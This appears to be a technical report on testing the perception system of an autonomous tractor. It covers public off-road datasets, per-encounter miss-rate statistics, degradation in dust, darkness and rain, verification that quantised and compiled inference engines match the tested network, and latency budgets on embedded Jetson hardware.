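| GOOSE | 10,000 pairs of images and lidar scans | A full year | Terrain and object classes in both |
| RELLIS-3D | About 13,000 frames | No extreme weather | Terrain and object classes in both |
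| FieldSAFE | About 2 hours in one 3.3 ha field | One October day | Obstacle types and positions on a map |
| NREC | 76,662 images with people, from 455 videos in two orchards | Four collections, 2013 to 2015 | Boxes around people, with visibility and pose |

Some conditions are less well covered than their frame counts suggest. ORAD-3D averages about 400 frames a drive, so its 1,170 frames of mud amount to about three drives, and the 343 snowy frames in its test set to less than one. Its weather categories do not include dust, which tractors raise when tilling in dry weather. ORAD-3D was recorded from a Mazda passenger car 1.44 m tall, while the NREC tractor carried its camera 3 m above the ground. A camera at that height looks down on a crop that would hide a person from the car.

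Sky, grass, trees and bushes make up 94% of the labelled pixels in RELLIS-3D. Many of the people in its lidar scans are operators walking behind the robot, so they are of little use for testing how well a network detects people ahead of the robot. *ConvBKI* (2023) reports that a mapping network trained on RELLIS-3D was hard to transfer to another off-road site, which had no clear path and contained buildings, a class missing from the training data.

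GOOSE covers the seasons best, and *Excavating in the Wild* (2024) adds 5,000 frames from an excavator and a walking robot. The GOOSE paper claims a wide range of weather conditions, but Min and colleagues list the dataset as having no extreme weather. A team that needs images of heavy rain should check the dataset itself before relying on either description.

FieldSAFE is the dataset closest to the example tractor's job. It records a tractor mowing grass among barrels, rocks, and child and adult mannequins while four people walk, sit and lie in the field. The tractor's sensors included thermal cameras and radar, which many later datasets lack. But four people on one autumn day cannot represent a farm's workforce over a year, and Kragh and colleagues had labelled only one of the two 20-minute sessions with moving people.

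Animals are even rarer in public datasets. Alves Ferreira Neto labelled only 27 in the whole Brazilian collection. An Australian dataset in *Multi-Modal Obstacle Detection in Unstructured Environments with Conditional Random Fields* (2017) includes cows in a dairy paddock, but only 120 of its frames have labels. Public data are good for training and for early comparisons of candidate networks, but the final test needs the manufacturer's own recordings from the farms and seasons it claims to cover.

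### Counting people instead of frames

If the example tractor films a kneeling worker for 30 s, it records 300 frames but only one encounter. As calculated in the first section, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The NREC set has 455 videos, but some contain no people and the rest show only eleven individuals. If the videos are split between training and testing roughly as the images are, about 115 are for testing. Even if each of these counted as an independent encounter and the system missed no one, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 2.6%.

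Per-frame scores also don't show whether a detector's misses are scattered across frames or concentrated on one person. The tractor takes 4.7 s, or about 46 frames, to drive from 24 m to 10 m. Two detectors could both find the person in 95% of frames over that distance. If the first misses only occasional frames, its tracker still confirms everyone long before 10 m, and its miss rate per person is zero. If the second finds nineteen people out of twenty in every frame but never finds the twentieth, who is lying down, its miss rate per person is 5%.

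For each encounter, the team records the distance at which the tracker confirms the person without losing them afterwards. The miss rate is the share of encounters in which this distance is below 10 m. If the manufacturer later wants to raise the speed limit, the same log gives a first estimate of the miss rate at 15 m, though the true rate may differ because a faster tractor captures fewer frames per metre.

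The NREC results are per image, but they help show which encounters to worry about. The table compares the detector that Pezzementi and colleagues designed for orchards with one that then led a benchmark for detecting pedestrians in cities. The comparison dates from 2017, so the pattern of results is more informative than the absolute scores.

| Test images | Orchard detector | City detector |
|---|---|---|
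| More than 70% of the person visible | 67.3 | 52.1 |
| 30 to 70% visible | 47.2 | 31.8 |
| Less than 30% visible | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| Medium size in the image, mostly 10 to 20 m away | 70.7 | 67.7 |
| Small in the image, mostly farther away | 47.6 | 15.7 |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 41.1 | 14.0 |

The two detectors score almost the same at medium size, but the orchard detector scores about three times as high on people who have fallen or climbed a ladder. A buyer who looked only at the medium-size row would see no reason to prefer it.

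Miss rates should be reported with false-alarm rates, since a detector can find everyone by reporting a person in every frame. The strictest setting in the NREC scores allows one false detection per 1,000 images, or 36 an hour at ten images a second. Waiting for a second frame to confirm each detection removes momentary errors, but a post mistaken for a person in one frame will usually be mistaken for one in the next. The team should therefore report false stops per hour from the complete chain, including the tracker.

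The manufacturer needs 299 encounters for each condition it wants to claim separately. Suppose a team records 290 encounters in clear air and nine in dust, all without a miss. Pooled, they support the 1% claim, but the nine in dust are too few to rule out a miss rate of 28% in dust. A tractor that missed 28% of people in dust could still have a pooled miss rate below 1%, because dust makes up only 3% of the encounters.

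With 100 encounters in each of the table's twelve cells, each kind of light gets 300 encounters and each state of the other factors gets 400. If the detector misses nobody in those 1,200 encounters, the team can claim a miss rate below 1% for dust, for night and for every other state, averaged over the other conditions the table combines with it. The same claim for a single cell, such as a person kneeling in the open in dust at night, would need 299 encounters in that cell, or 3,588 to cover all twelve.

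### Dust, darkness and rain

Alves Ferreira Neto measured how much real dust, darkness and rain degrade image segmentation. The researchers trained nine variants of a segmentation network on 4,475 images from all conditions. They then replaced the clear daytime images in a test set step by step with dusty, dark or rainy ones until no clear ones remained. To make dust, they drove a pickup truck back and forth in front of the cameras.

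The scores below are mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. It then averages the results over the classes. The middle column gives scores for the variant that did best on the mixed test set.

| Test images | Best variant overall (%) | Range of all nine (%) |
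|---|---|---|
| Test track, day | 87.1 | 83.6–87.7 |
| Test track, day with dust | 84.8 | 83.1–86.0 |
| Test track, night | 85.4 | 80.1–85.4 |
| Test track, night with dust | 65.7 | 65.7–75.5 |
| Unpaved road, day | 75.5 | 71.9–77.4 |
| Unpaved road, rain | 60.3 | 53.3–63.6 |

Dust alone lowered the best variant's score by 2 points and darkness alone by 2, but the two together lowered it by 21. A team that had tested only dust by day and clear air by night would have expected a loss of about 4.

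Scores in fair weather also did not predict the ranking in rain. The variant with the lowest daytime score on unpaved roads (71.9%) had the highest score in rain (63.6%). The variant with the highest daytime score fell from 77.4% to 54.5%, one of the worst scores in rain.

The study also shows why a whole-image score is unsuitable for a safety function. People fill 0.08% of the pixels on average, so a network that missed every person would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of pixel accuracy. Two of the variants labelled about 98% of pixels correctly, but one scored 76% on people and the other 53%.

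These results are probably optimistic. The study split its images at random across places and conditions, so the training set may well have included close copies of test frames. The networks were also trained on every kind of bad weather they were tested on. The rain results come from roads because the researchers didn't want the car to get stuck in the mud on the test track, so they leave out wet off-road ground, where a wrong label does the most damage.

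### A road study with a stopping distance

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, come closer to measuring a miss rate at a given distance in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and averaged the confidence of five detectors. The car passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m of the sign, and did not drop below 0.75 afterwards. They ran 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, and then 1,056 harsher ones.

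Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather conditions, but failures also occurred in clear weather. On a clear day with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 m and reached 0.75 only at 13.55 m. In rain at night, it rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car drew nearer, and passed the threshold at about 12.5 m.

The test criterion transfers well to a tractor because it ties detection to the distance the vehicle needs and catches a detector that finds an object and then loses it. The measured distances don't transfer. The example tractor needs only 10 m, so a detection at 13.55 m would be in time, but a stop sign is a flat red octagon designed to be noticed, unlike a person crouching in stubble. An average over five detectors also can't give the miss rate of the one network that a tractor runs. All 972 scenarios use the same sign on the same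 road, so their coverage is wide but includes very few independent objects. Vassilev and colleagues saw similar degradation with a real car, though in far fewer tests.

### Artificial haze and real dirt

Teams can film in fog only when it occurs, so many add it to clear images by computer instead. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) used this method to test person detectors in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*. They applied blur, haze and other changes to labelled images to find the point at which detection broke down. In some cases, performance collapsed after a change that a human viewer could barely see. Philip Koopman, a co-author, stressed in a 2018 blog post of the same title that ordinary blur or haze can be enough to make such a system fail, without a deliberate attack.

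Pezzementi and colleagues simulated haze and defocus using distances from a stereo camera, because real haze affects distant objects more. In the standard model, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−3d/V) of its contrast, where V is the visibility. At the example tractor's visibility limit of 50 m, a person 10 m away keeps 55% of their contrast and a person 24 m away only 24%. A filter that greys the whole picture evenly would make the near person too hard to find or the far one too easy. The team nevertheless found that simpler filters could predict robustness to the realistic ones in some cases. They continued the work in *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (2021).

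Whether artificially damaged images can replace real bad-weather images in testing is still in dispute. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared the scores of networks trained on clear city streets on both kinds of image. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that teams don't need to collect real bad-weather images. That conclusion is too strong for a safety test, because the correlation shows only that networks which cope well with one kind of image tend to cope well with the other. It can't be used to convert a miss rate under artificial fog into a miss rate under real fog. The comparison also included no farm dust.

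In the off-road study, Alves Ferreira Neto also tested the nine variants with artificial fog and noise. The variant that came last in both tests came first in real rain, so a team that had used those two filters to choose a network for wet weather would have rejected the best one. This evidence is limited because fog differs from rain and nine closely related networks are a small sample.

Measuring the effect of dirt on the lens requires a physical test. One inexpensive method is to mount two identical cameras side by side, smear a weighed amount of mud on the cover glass of one, and record the same approaches with both. The two cameras record the same person in the same light, so apart from the small shift in viewpoint, any difference comes from the mud. Artificially degraded images are best for finding weak points quickly, before the team spends a week confirming them in the field. Even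 real recordings have limits when a team only plays them back to the network. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that such tests do not reveal failures of the whole vehicle.

### When the ground is wrong

Errors in classifying the ground need a different measure, because mistaking a ditch for grass has very different consequences from mistaking grass for a ditch. Kragh and colleagues explain that farm ground is harder to classify than a street, where almost anything that sticks up is an obstacle. Tall grass in a field also sticks up, but a mower is supposed to drive into it, so they add a third category, "processable", to drivable and not drivable. A vehicle whose network has learnt to treat tall grass this way will also drive into anything the grass hides.

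Mean intersection over union treats mistaking drivable ground for a hazard the same as mistaking a hazard for drivable ground, but assigning a cost to each error distinguishes them. In this example, a needless stop costs the farmer €10 in time, and a wrong "drivable" label costs the amounts below, which are all assumed and exclude injury. The tractor should stop when the probability of a hazard times the cost of missing it exceeds €10.

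| Ground ahead | Cost of driving on | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ditch, tractor overturns | €50,000 | 0.02% |
| Hidden stump, broken tines | €2,000 | 0.5% |
| Soft soil, tractor needs a tow | €500 | 2% |

A segmentation network normally gives each pixel its most probable label. If the only labels are "grass" and "ditch", it would label a patch with a 40% chance of being a ditch as grass, and the tractor would drive across it. Lowering the threshold for "ditch" to 0.02% works only if the network's scores are true probabilities, and checking that one in 5,000 patches with that score is a ditch would take many thousands of labelled patches. Ditches don't move, so it is easier to survey them before the job and use satellite positioning to keep the tractor away from them.

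Missing a ditch completely also barely changes a pixel score, because a ditch seen from a tractor fills only a few rows of the image. With a camera 3 m above the ground and 720 pixel rows covering an assumed 50° vertical field of view, a ditch half a metre wide fills about eleven rows at 10 m and two at 24 m. Ground hazards should be counted by encounter, as people are. Each approach to a ditch is one encounter, and the result is the distance at which lasting detection begins.

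Labels for testing whether a tractor detects hidden hazards cannot come from the tractor's pictures, because a person labelling them cannot see a stump under the grass either. Kragh and colleagues mapped their field from a drone before mowing, at 2 cm per pixel, and labelled the map by hand. This method captures rocks and ditches, but to locate stumps someone has to walk the field or ask the farmer. To find soft soil, someone has to probe the ground on the day of the test, since a hollow that supports a tractor in August may be too soft in November.

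## Checking that the network on the vehicle matches the one that was tested

Teams usually train a network on a desktop computer with a large graphics card, and many measure its miss rate there too. They then convert it into an inference engine for the vehicle, which runs faster and takes less memory but no longer does exactly the same arithmetic. A kneeling worker who scores 0.51 on the desktop may score 0.49 on the tractor and be missed if the detection threshold is 0.5.

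### What changes on the way to the vehicle

The differences begin before the network runs. Training images are often JPEG files, and *SysNoise* (2023) found that common software libraries decode the same file into slightly different colours. Accuracy dropped when the library changed after training. A vehicle's camera may not produce JPEGs, and many cameras deliver brightness and colour separately, so the software has to convert them to red, green and blue.

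*Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) lists further mismatches, including cropping, resizing and the order of the colour channels. Some libraries store red first and others store blue first. If the vehicle's software mixes them up, an orange safety jacket appears blue to the network. The software doesn't crash, and the network may still find most people, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. Resizing mistakes are just as easy to miss. When software halves an image by keeping every second pixel, a fence wire one pixel wide either stays at full contrast or disappears. Averaging neighbouring pixels always leaves it at half contrast.

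The network itself changes next. Pruning deletes weights, the numbers fitted in training, that are close to zero. Fusion merges neighbouring layers into one operation. For example, a convolution layer computes Wx + b, and the normalisation layer after it often subtracts a mean μ, divides by √(σ² + ε), multiplies by γ and adds β. One layer can do both jobs with the weights

W′ = γW/√(σ² + ε) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

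as in the microscopy network of *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025). On paper the output is identical, but a computer rounds at different points.

The compiler then picks a numerical routine for each layer, and two routines may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Such differences are usually tiny in the output. Quantisation, which stores and computes the numbers in fewer bits, can cause much larger differences.

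### The arithmetic of quantisation

Quantisation replaces each number x with an integer

q = round(x/s) + z,

where s is the step size and z is the integer that stands for zero. The engine recovers x approximately as s(q − z). Eight bits give 256 integers with 255 steps between them, so a range of −6 to 6 has a step of 12/255, or 0.047, and a rounding error of up to 0.024. With z = 128, the value 0.2 becomes 132, which converts back to 0.19.

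Suppose a few rare values reach 60. Stretching the range to ±60 increases the step to 0.47 and the largest rounding error to 0.24, so 0.2 now rounds to zero. Keeping the range at ±6 preserves the small values but clips the large ones, so 7 and 60 both become 6.

The team has to set each range before the vehicle drives. To do this, it runs calibration images through the network and records the values in every layer. If all the images come from sunny days in June, one layer's values might stay within ±6. At night, headlights on a reflective vest might produce a value of 15 in that layer, and the engine would clip it to 6, the same value it gives a moderately bright post.

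Dust causes the opposite problem because it shrinks differences. Suppose that in clear air a worker differs from the stubble behind her by 0.4 in an early layer, and that dust leaves a quarter of the contrast. The difference falls to 0.1, which is still two steps in the narrow range. But if the team has added night images and their glare has stretched the range to ±60, 0.1 is only a fifth of a step and will usually vanish. Adding more conditions to the calibration set can therefore make one of them worse. (All these values are assumed.)

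The calibration method can matter as much as the images. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports that a drone's person detector scored 0.702 before quantisation. After quantisation, the same weights scored 0.694 when the developers set the ranges from the smallest and largest values, but 0.361 with the software library's default method, a moving average. A moving average smooths out rare peaks, so the engine probably clipped them.

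### How much detection suffers

In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted five sizes of one detector and tested them on public photographs, with and without artificial damage. Their score is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws better-fitting boxes. The noise column below is calculated from the relative losses they report.

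| Model and number format | Clean images | Light noise | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 32-bit | 40.5 | 30.6 | 3.8 |
| Smallest, 16-bit | 40.4 | 30.5 | 2.2 |
| Smallest, 8-bit | 33.3 | 23.5 | 2.6 |
| Largest, 32-bit | 55.1 | 49.0 | 61.3 |
| Largest, 16-bit | 55.1 | 49.0 | 18.2 |
| Largest, 8-bit | 52.0 | 45.5 | 18.4 |

Eight-bit precision lowered the smallest model's score by 7 points and the largest model's by 3. This is awkward for field robots because their low-power computers are better suited to small models. The smallest model lost 18% of its score on clean images and 23% on images with light noise, the kind of grain a camera produces in the dark. Blur did not increase the relative loss in the same way.

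Karimov and colleagues describe the 8-bit engines as the fastest, but in their own measurements on a desktop graphics card, the 16-bit engine was faster at every model size. The result may differ on a vehicle's computer, so a team should measure both engines there before accepting the 8-bit engine's loss of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) made that comparison for a detector on a Jetson Thor and deployed the 16-bit engine, because an 8-bit floating-point format lowered accuracy by 3 to 5% and 16 bits by only 0.2 to 0.4%. Going below 8 bits is riskier. The line detector in *MiLSD* (2026) scored 10.6 at full precision, 10.0 at 8 bits and 0.7 at 4 bits, and retraining it for 4 bits raised the score only to 6.9.

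To handle bad weather, Karimov and colleagues also tried calibrating on a mixture of clean and damaged images. This helped the largest model on noisy images but made no consistent difference to the others. The result is weak evidence against mixed calibration, because the damaged images may hardly have changed the ranges. For three of the five model sizes, both calibrations gave the same clean-image score to four decimal places. The tests did not include real dust or headlight glare.

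An average over all objects is a poor measure of how well a network detects distant ones. With the camera from the previous section and an image halved in size for the network, a worker crouching to 0.9 m is about 14 pixels tall at 24 m and 35 pixels at 10 m. The 8-bit drone detector found 59% of people 12 to 20 pixels tall, 73% of those between 20 and 32 pixels, and 80% of those between 32 and 72. People who appear smaller are harder to find, but these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from quantisation. To measure that, a team has to run the network before and after quantisation on the same images of people and compare the detection rates at each size.

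Pruning can also harm the recognition of rare classes without noticeably lowering average pixel accuracy. People fill so little of each image that a developer who prunes until average accuracy starts to fall could unknowingly remove the weights that recognise people.

Quantisation also tends to change the network's low-confidence answers. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that conversion to 8 bits changed a small image classifier's answer on 27 of 1,000 pictures. Before conversion, the classifier's average confidence was 0.42 on those 27 and 0.83 overall. In two larger networks, conversion changed 8.0% and 6.8% of answers. On a farm, the low-confidence cases are likely to include people half hidden in a crop and objects that were rare in the training data.

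### Conversions that fail outright

In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), Kaur, Singh and colleagues replayed the same 50 greenhouse recordings of cucumbers on a laptop, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi. Converting the whole detector to 8 bits cut detection time on the Pi from 1,929 to 793 ms, but the detector then found nothing in any image.

The detector's final output holds box coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 in one block of numbers with a single step size. The step was 7.71, so every score rounded to zero. Better calibration cannot fix this, because the smallest step that reaches 640 is 640/255, or about 2.5, and a score of at most 1 is less than half of that. Leaving the last part of the network in 32 bits restored detection, with a running time of 1,406 ms. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes a similar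 failure, with a class score of zero at all 8,400 positions in the image, but does not identify the cause.

A detector that finds nothing is easy to notice, but smaller disagreements are easier to miss. With the detector still in 32 bits, the Pi found every cucumber that the laptop found, and the boxes overlapped by 0.994 on average, where 1 is identical. The detector's own outlines of the fruit overlapped by only 0.823 on average and 0.447 in the worst case. If a tractor uses such outlines to find the edge of drivable ground, comparing only the boxes would not reveal these differences.

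### Two builds of the same network

Compiling the same network twice can produce two different engines. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for its own processors, times several routines for each layer and keeps the fastest. When two routines are almost equally fast, background activity on the computer can affect which one TensorRT keeps.

In *Demystifying TensorRT* (2021), Shafi, Rai and colleagues built three engines from each of several networks on each of two Jetson boards. Some pairs of engines agreed completely, while others disagreed on up to 0.8% of 60,000 predictions. The classifier ResNet-18 took 13.9 ms on average with one engine and 9.0 ms with another on the same board. Average accuracy barely reflected the disagreements. ResNet-18's error rates on noisy images differed by at most 0.04 percentage points between the boards, yet its engines disagreed on about 360 to 380 predictions.

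The versions tested then are long out of date, but repeated builds still typically do not return bit-identical results, according to *Precision Control* in NVIDIA's current documentation. One source of variation was removed in version 11.0, which requires the developer to specify the precision of every value. In version 10, two builds could even use routines with different precisions, according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. Developers can save the compiler's choices in an editable timing cache and force the next build to repeat them.

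An engine behaves much more consistently once it is built. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* states that the same input in the same environment will produce the same output, apart from a few operations such as random number generation. On machines with many cameras, however, an image's result can depend on its position in a batch and on the other images processed with it. A test that feeds in one image at a time would not reproduce this effect.

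By default, NVIDIA guarantees that an engine works correctly only with the operating system, processor type, graphics processor model and TensorRT version the developer used to build it. TensorRT versions often differ between machines. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) used 10.4.0 on a desktop card, 8.6.2 on an AGX Orin and 8.5.2.2 on an Orin Nano. If 500 tractors each compile the network into an engine when they first start up, the manufacturer may have 500 different engines in the field and test results for only one. The manufacturer should build the engine once and copy that file to identical computers.

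### Replaying the same recordings

Most teams choose between candidate networks on a desktop and rebuild the inference engine many times, so they need a way to check that earlier test results still apply to the final engine. A team that runs all its perception tests on the final engine doesn't need this check.

Developers start by freezing the engine, the compiled file that runs the network, and recording its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The record should also include the trained network, the calibration images, the preprocessing code, the compiler version, and the computer's hardware model and power mode. The tractor should verify the file's digital signature at every start, because NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted code.

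Next, the team replays the same recordings through the desktop version and the vehicle's computer, from the raw camera output to the tracker. The replay starts from raw output because saved JPEGs would hide any difference in colour conversion. The recordings should not include the calibration images, because the engine's ranges already fit them. If the results differ, the team can feed the desktop's preprocessed images into the engine. If the difference then disappears, it came from the preprocessing.

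The comparison should count decisions separately for each condition. In this invented example, the team replays the 1,200 encounters in the tractor's test set and counts the people each version fails to confirm before 10 m.

| Air | Encounters | Missed by both | Only by the desktop version | Only by the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Dust | 400 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Fog | 400 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
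| Total | 1,200 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The inference engine and the desktop version each miss 14 people overall, or 1.2%. In dust, however, the engine misses ten people and the desktop version misses three. The calibration set is the likely cause of this difference.

The team has to set its tolerance before it sees the results. Even if the tolerance is no additional misses, passing a test of 1,200 encounters shows with 95% confidence only that the engine loses fewer than 0.25% of the people the desktop version finds. That is more than twice the tractor's total allowed miss rate of 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that conversion losses take up no more than a tenth of the allowed rate would require 30,000 encounters without a loss.

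Comparing the distances at which the engine and the desktop version confirm a person gives more information from each recording. For example, a rule might allow the engine to confirm a person at most two frames, or 0.6 m, later than the desktop version. If the engine always meets this rule, the people at risk are those whom the desktop version confirms between 10 and 10.6 m, and they can be counted from the log. The comparison reveals a deteriorating engine before it misses anyone, though it does not prove a rate.

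The team repeats the replay after every rebuild, even if only the compiler has changed. Matching results show that the desktop evidence applies to the vehicle. They don't show that the network is accurate, because both versions could fail to detect the worker at the leaking pipe and still match.

### Code that an engineer can read

For small networks, ACETONE is an alternative to a compiler that chooses routines by timing them. It translates a trained network into plain C code, layer by layer, for use in aircraft. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that the code carries out the operations in the network's description and that its output matches the training software's to within numerical error. An engineer can trace each layer to a piece of code, and analysis software can calculate a worst-case execution time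 (WCET), an upper bound on how long the code can take.

This approach makes the network slower. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended the tool from one processor core to several and tried it on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Using four cores reduced the calculated bound on running time by only 8%, from 29 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two large layers at the start were still not divided among the cores. At an assumed one billion cycles a second, that is 27 s, while inference on the example tractor must finish within 40 ms. The bound was calculated for an older, simpler processor that the analysis software supports, so it overstates the time on a modern one. But even the part of the network that ran in parallel took 186 million cycles on the real four-core chip, or 0.19 s at the same assumed rate.

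ACETONE therefore suits small networks, such as one that checks whether the lens is dirty, better than the main person detector. Fixed-point arithmetic can lower the time bound. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), which describes an earlier C generator, reports a bound of 752 ms for a network in fixed point and 30,381 ms in floating point on the same slow core. But fixed point brings back rounding and clipping, so the team still has to replay its recordings.

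Any such translation depends on an exact description of the network. Many tools exchange networks in the ONNX format, whose definitions leave some room for interpretation. If the only instruction is "resize by half", two tools can both follow it but sample different pixels. A working group called SONNX is preparing a safety-related profile, a version of ONNX with unambiguous rules. DATE's *SONNX*, the programme entry for a talk at the 2026 design and test conference, announces the group's aims, method and "initial results". Until the profile is finished, a manufacturer has to define each operation in its network itself and test that the vehicle's software matches those definitions.

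## Bounding the response time on embedded hardware

The engine must give the right answer early enough for the tractor to stop. The first section divided the example tractor's half second using typical times. A latency budget instead sets a limit that each step must meet even on its slowest run. Most steps therefore need more time. Suppose the developers fit a faster brake valve, which builds up pressure in 130 ms instead of 200 ms, and give the 70 ms saved to other steps (all values assumed).

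| Step | Limit (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next exposure | 100 | 100 |
| Exposure and readout | 50 | 150 |
| Preprocessing | 15 | 165 |
| Inference, with postprocessing and tracking | 60 | 225 |
| Confirmation in a second frame | 100 | 325 |
| Planning | 25 | 350 |
| Vehicle network | 20 | 370 |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 130 | 500 |

The inference limit gives the neural network its original 40 ms and allows 20 ms for postprocessing and tracking. Exposure and readout get 30 ms more than before because the camera needs more light at dusk. The limits for preprocessing, inference and planning add up to 100 ms, exactly the interval between frames. If all three run on the same computer and use their full limits, one frame that takes 10 ms too long makes every later frame 10 ms late until some take less than 100 ms to process.

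### Deadlines, jitter and stale pictures

A deadline is the latest time a step may finish. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard deadlines, which a designer must guarantee, from soft ones, which a system may occasionally miss. Stopping for a person requires a hard deadline, but much of the research on graphics processors (GPUs) deals with soft ones.

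Jitter is the variation in response time, often given as the difference between the slowest and fastest runs. A step that always takes 55 ms meets a 60 ms limit, but one that averages 30 ms and takes 90 ms once a minute does not, even though it looks faster in a data sheet.

A result is stale when the picture it came from is too old to act on. The budget requires planning to finish within 150 ms of the start of the exposure. If the computer falls behind and the software keeps three pictures waiting in a queue, each result is 300 ms older than it should be, and the tractor has driven another 90 cm. The frame rate is still ten pictures a second. Developers can prevent the queue by keeping only the newest picture. They can also stamp each picture with its exposure time so the planning software can reject old results.

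### Why the same network is slower on some frames

A typical detection network performs the same operations on every image, so its running time should be constant. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten timed runs of GPU code that contained no conditional branches. The first layer took between 0.323 and 0.327 ms, but the whole network took between 16 and 54 ms. The code cannot account for this variation, and ten runs are too few to tell whether it was a start-up effect.

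Shared memory is one likely cause of such variation. On Jetson modules, the GPU and CPU share memory chips and slow each other down when both move a lot of data. *Ripple* (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's GB10, a larger chip that also shares its memory. Reading a value from memory took a CPU core 126 ns on average, but 284 ns while the GPU was streaming data.

*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that, on NVIDIA's Orin chip, moving the interfering program to a different cluster of cores worked much better than reserving part of the CPU's cache for the safety software. Reserving cache helped less on Orin than on another chip, and two of the ways of dividing the cache were worse than not dividing it.

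The wiring between sensors and computer can also be a bottleneck. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) found that extra traffic on a Jetson Orin Nano's sensor bus lengthened the time from a motion sensor's signal to the computer's decision by 78%, while loading the CPU made no difference. The increase was only 0.25 ms, but testing under CPU load alone would not have revealed it.

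GPU scheduling adds another uncertainty. A network runs on the GPU as a series of small programs, called kernels, which a hardware scheduler distributes among blocks of cores called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The Orin Nano has eight. NVIDIA doesn't document the scheduler's rules, and most accelerators lack the circuitry to interrupt a kernel once it has started, as Zou and colleagues explain. If a weed-mapping network has just started a kernel that occupies the whole GPU for 20 ms, the person detector may have to wait that long.

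In *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, Kang (2026) produced such collisions by running a language model on a Jetson Orin alongside an image classifier that started ten times a second. The median time per word fragment hardly changed, but 31% of the fragments took 42 to 43 ms, and about a third would miss a 28 ms deadline.

Power settings also change the timing, so response times measured in one power mode may not hold if the vehicle ships in another. On the boards in Kang's study, the 15 W mode fixed the memory clock at 2,133 MHz and the 25 W mode at 3,199 MHz. Kang used a program that picks the slowest GPU speed predicted to meet a deadline. When the program relied on timings from the 25 W mode but the memory ran at the 15 W speed, an Orin NX missed 25 to 28% of its deadlines. New timings at the correct memory speed reduced this to less than 1%. The deadlines were barely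 longer than the network's shortest running time, so a tractor with looser deadlines would miss fewer.

Slowdowns from heat take longer to appear. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model on its CPU began to throttle, or lower its clock speed to prevent overheating, 14 to 17 minutes into each session, and lost about 24% of its speed. After such a loss, a step that normally takes 48 ms would take 63 ms and exceed the tractor's limit. A Jetson in the same study stayed at or below 65 °C. *ThermE* (2026) found that the GPU on an AGX Orin also heats the CPU, raising its temperature by 0.86 °C for each degree the GPU warms.

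Running the computer more slowly from the start can help prevent throttling. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan throttled 1,823 times in half an hour. Lowering its maximum clock speed by 25% reduced the frame rate by only about 15% and left the network's outputs identical. For the tractor, a steady response time of 56 ms is better than one that rises from 48 ms to 63 ms on a hot afternoon.

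Postprocessing takes longer when the detector proposes more bounding boxes. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and the software compares boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. For n boxes, this takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. If 100 boxes take 0.2 ms (an assumed value), 1,000 take about 20 ms, which is the whole allowance for postprocessing and tracking. The number of boxes could rise this much when a picking crew is in view or when dust produces hundreds of weak detections.

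Developers can keep only the 300 highest-scoring boxes, which would take about 2 ms. But a half-hidden person may score lower than 300 apples and be discarded, so the perception tests need to be run with this cap in place.

### A network under load

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, compared running the same network on the GPU and on the CPU of a loaded computer. The study concerns medical devices, but it used a Jetson Orin Nano and a deadline of 100 ms, the interval between the tractor's frames. The network was MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, which used 16-bit numbers on the GPU and 32-bit numbers on the CPU. Swami tested each CPU load in ten trials of 500 runs. The combined load kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, and added disk writes and four Bluetooth connections.

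| Load | GPU, mean (ms) | CPU, mean (ms) | CPU, 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| CPU 25% | 10.6 | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| CPU 50% | 10.6 | 57.8 | 115.8 |
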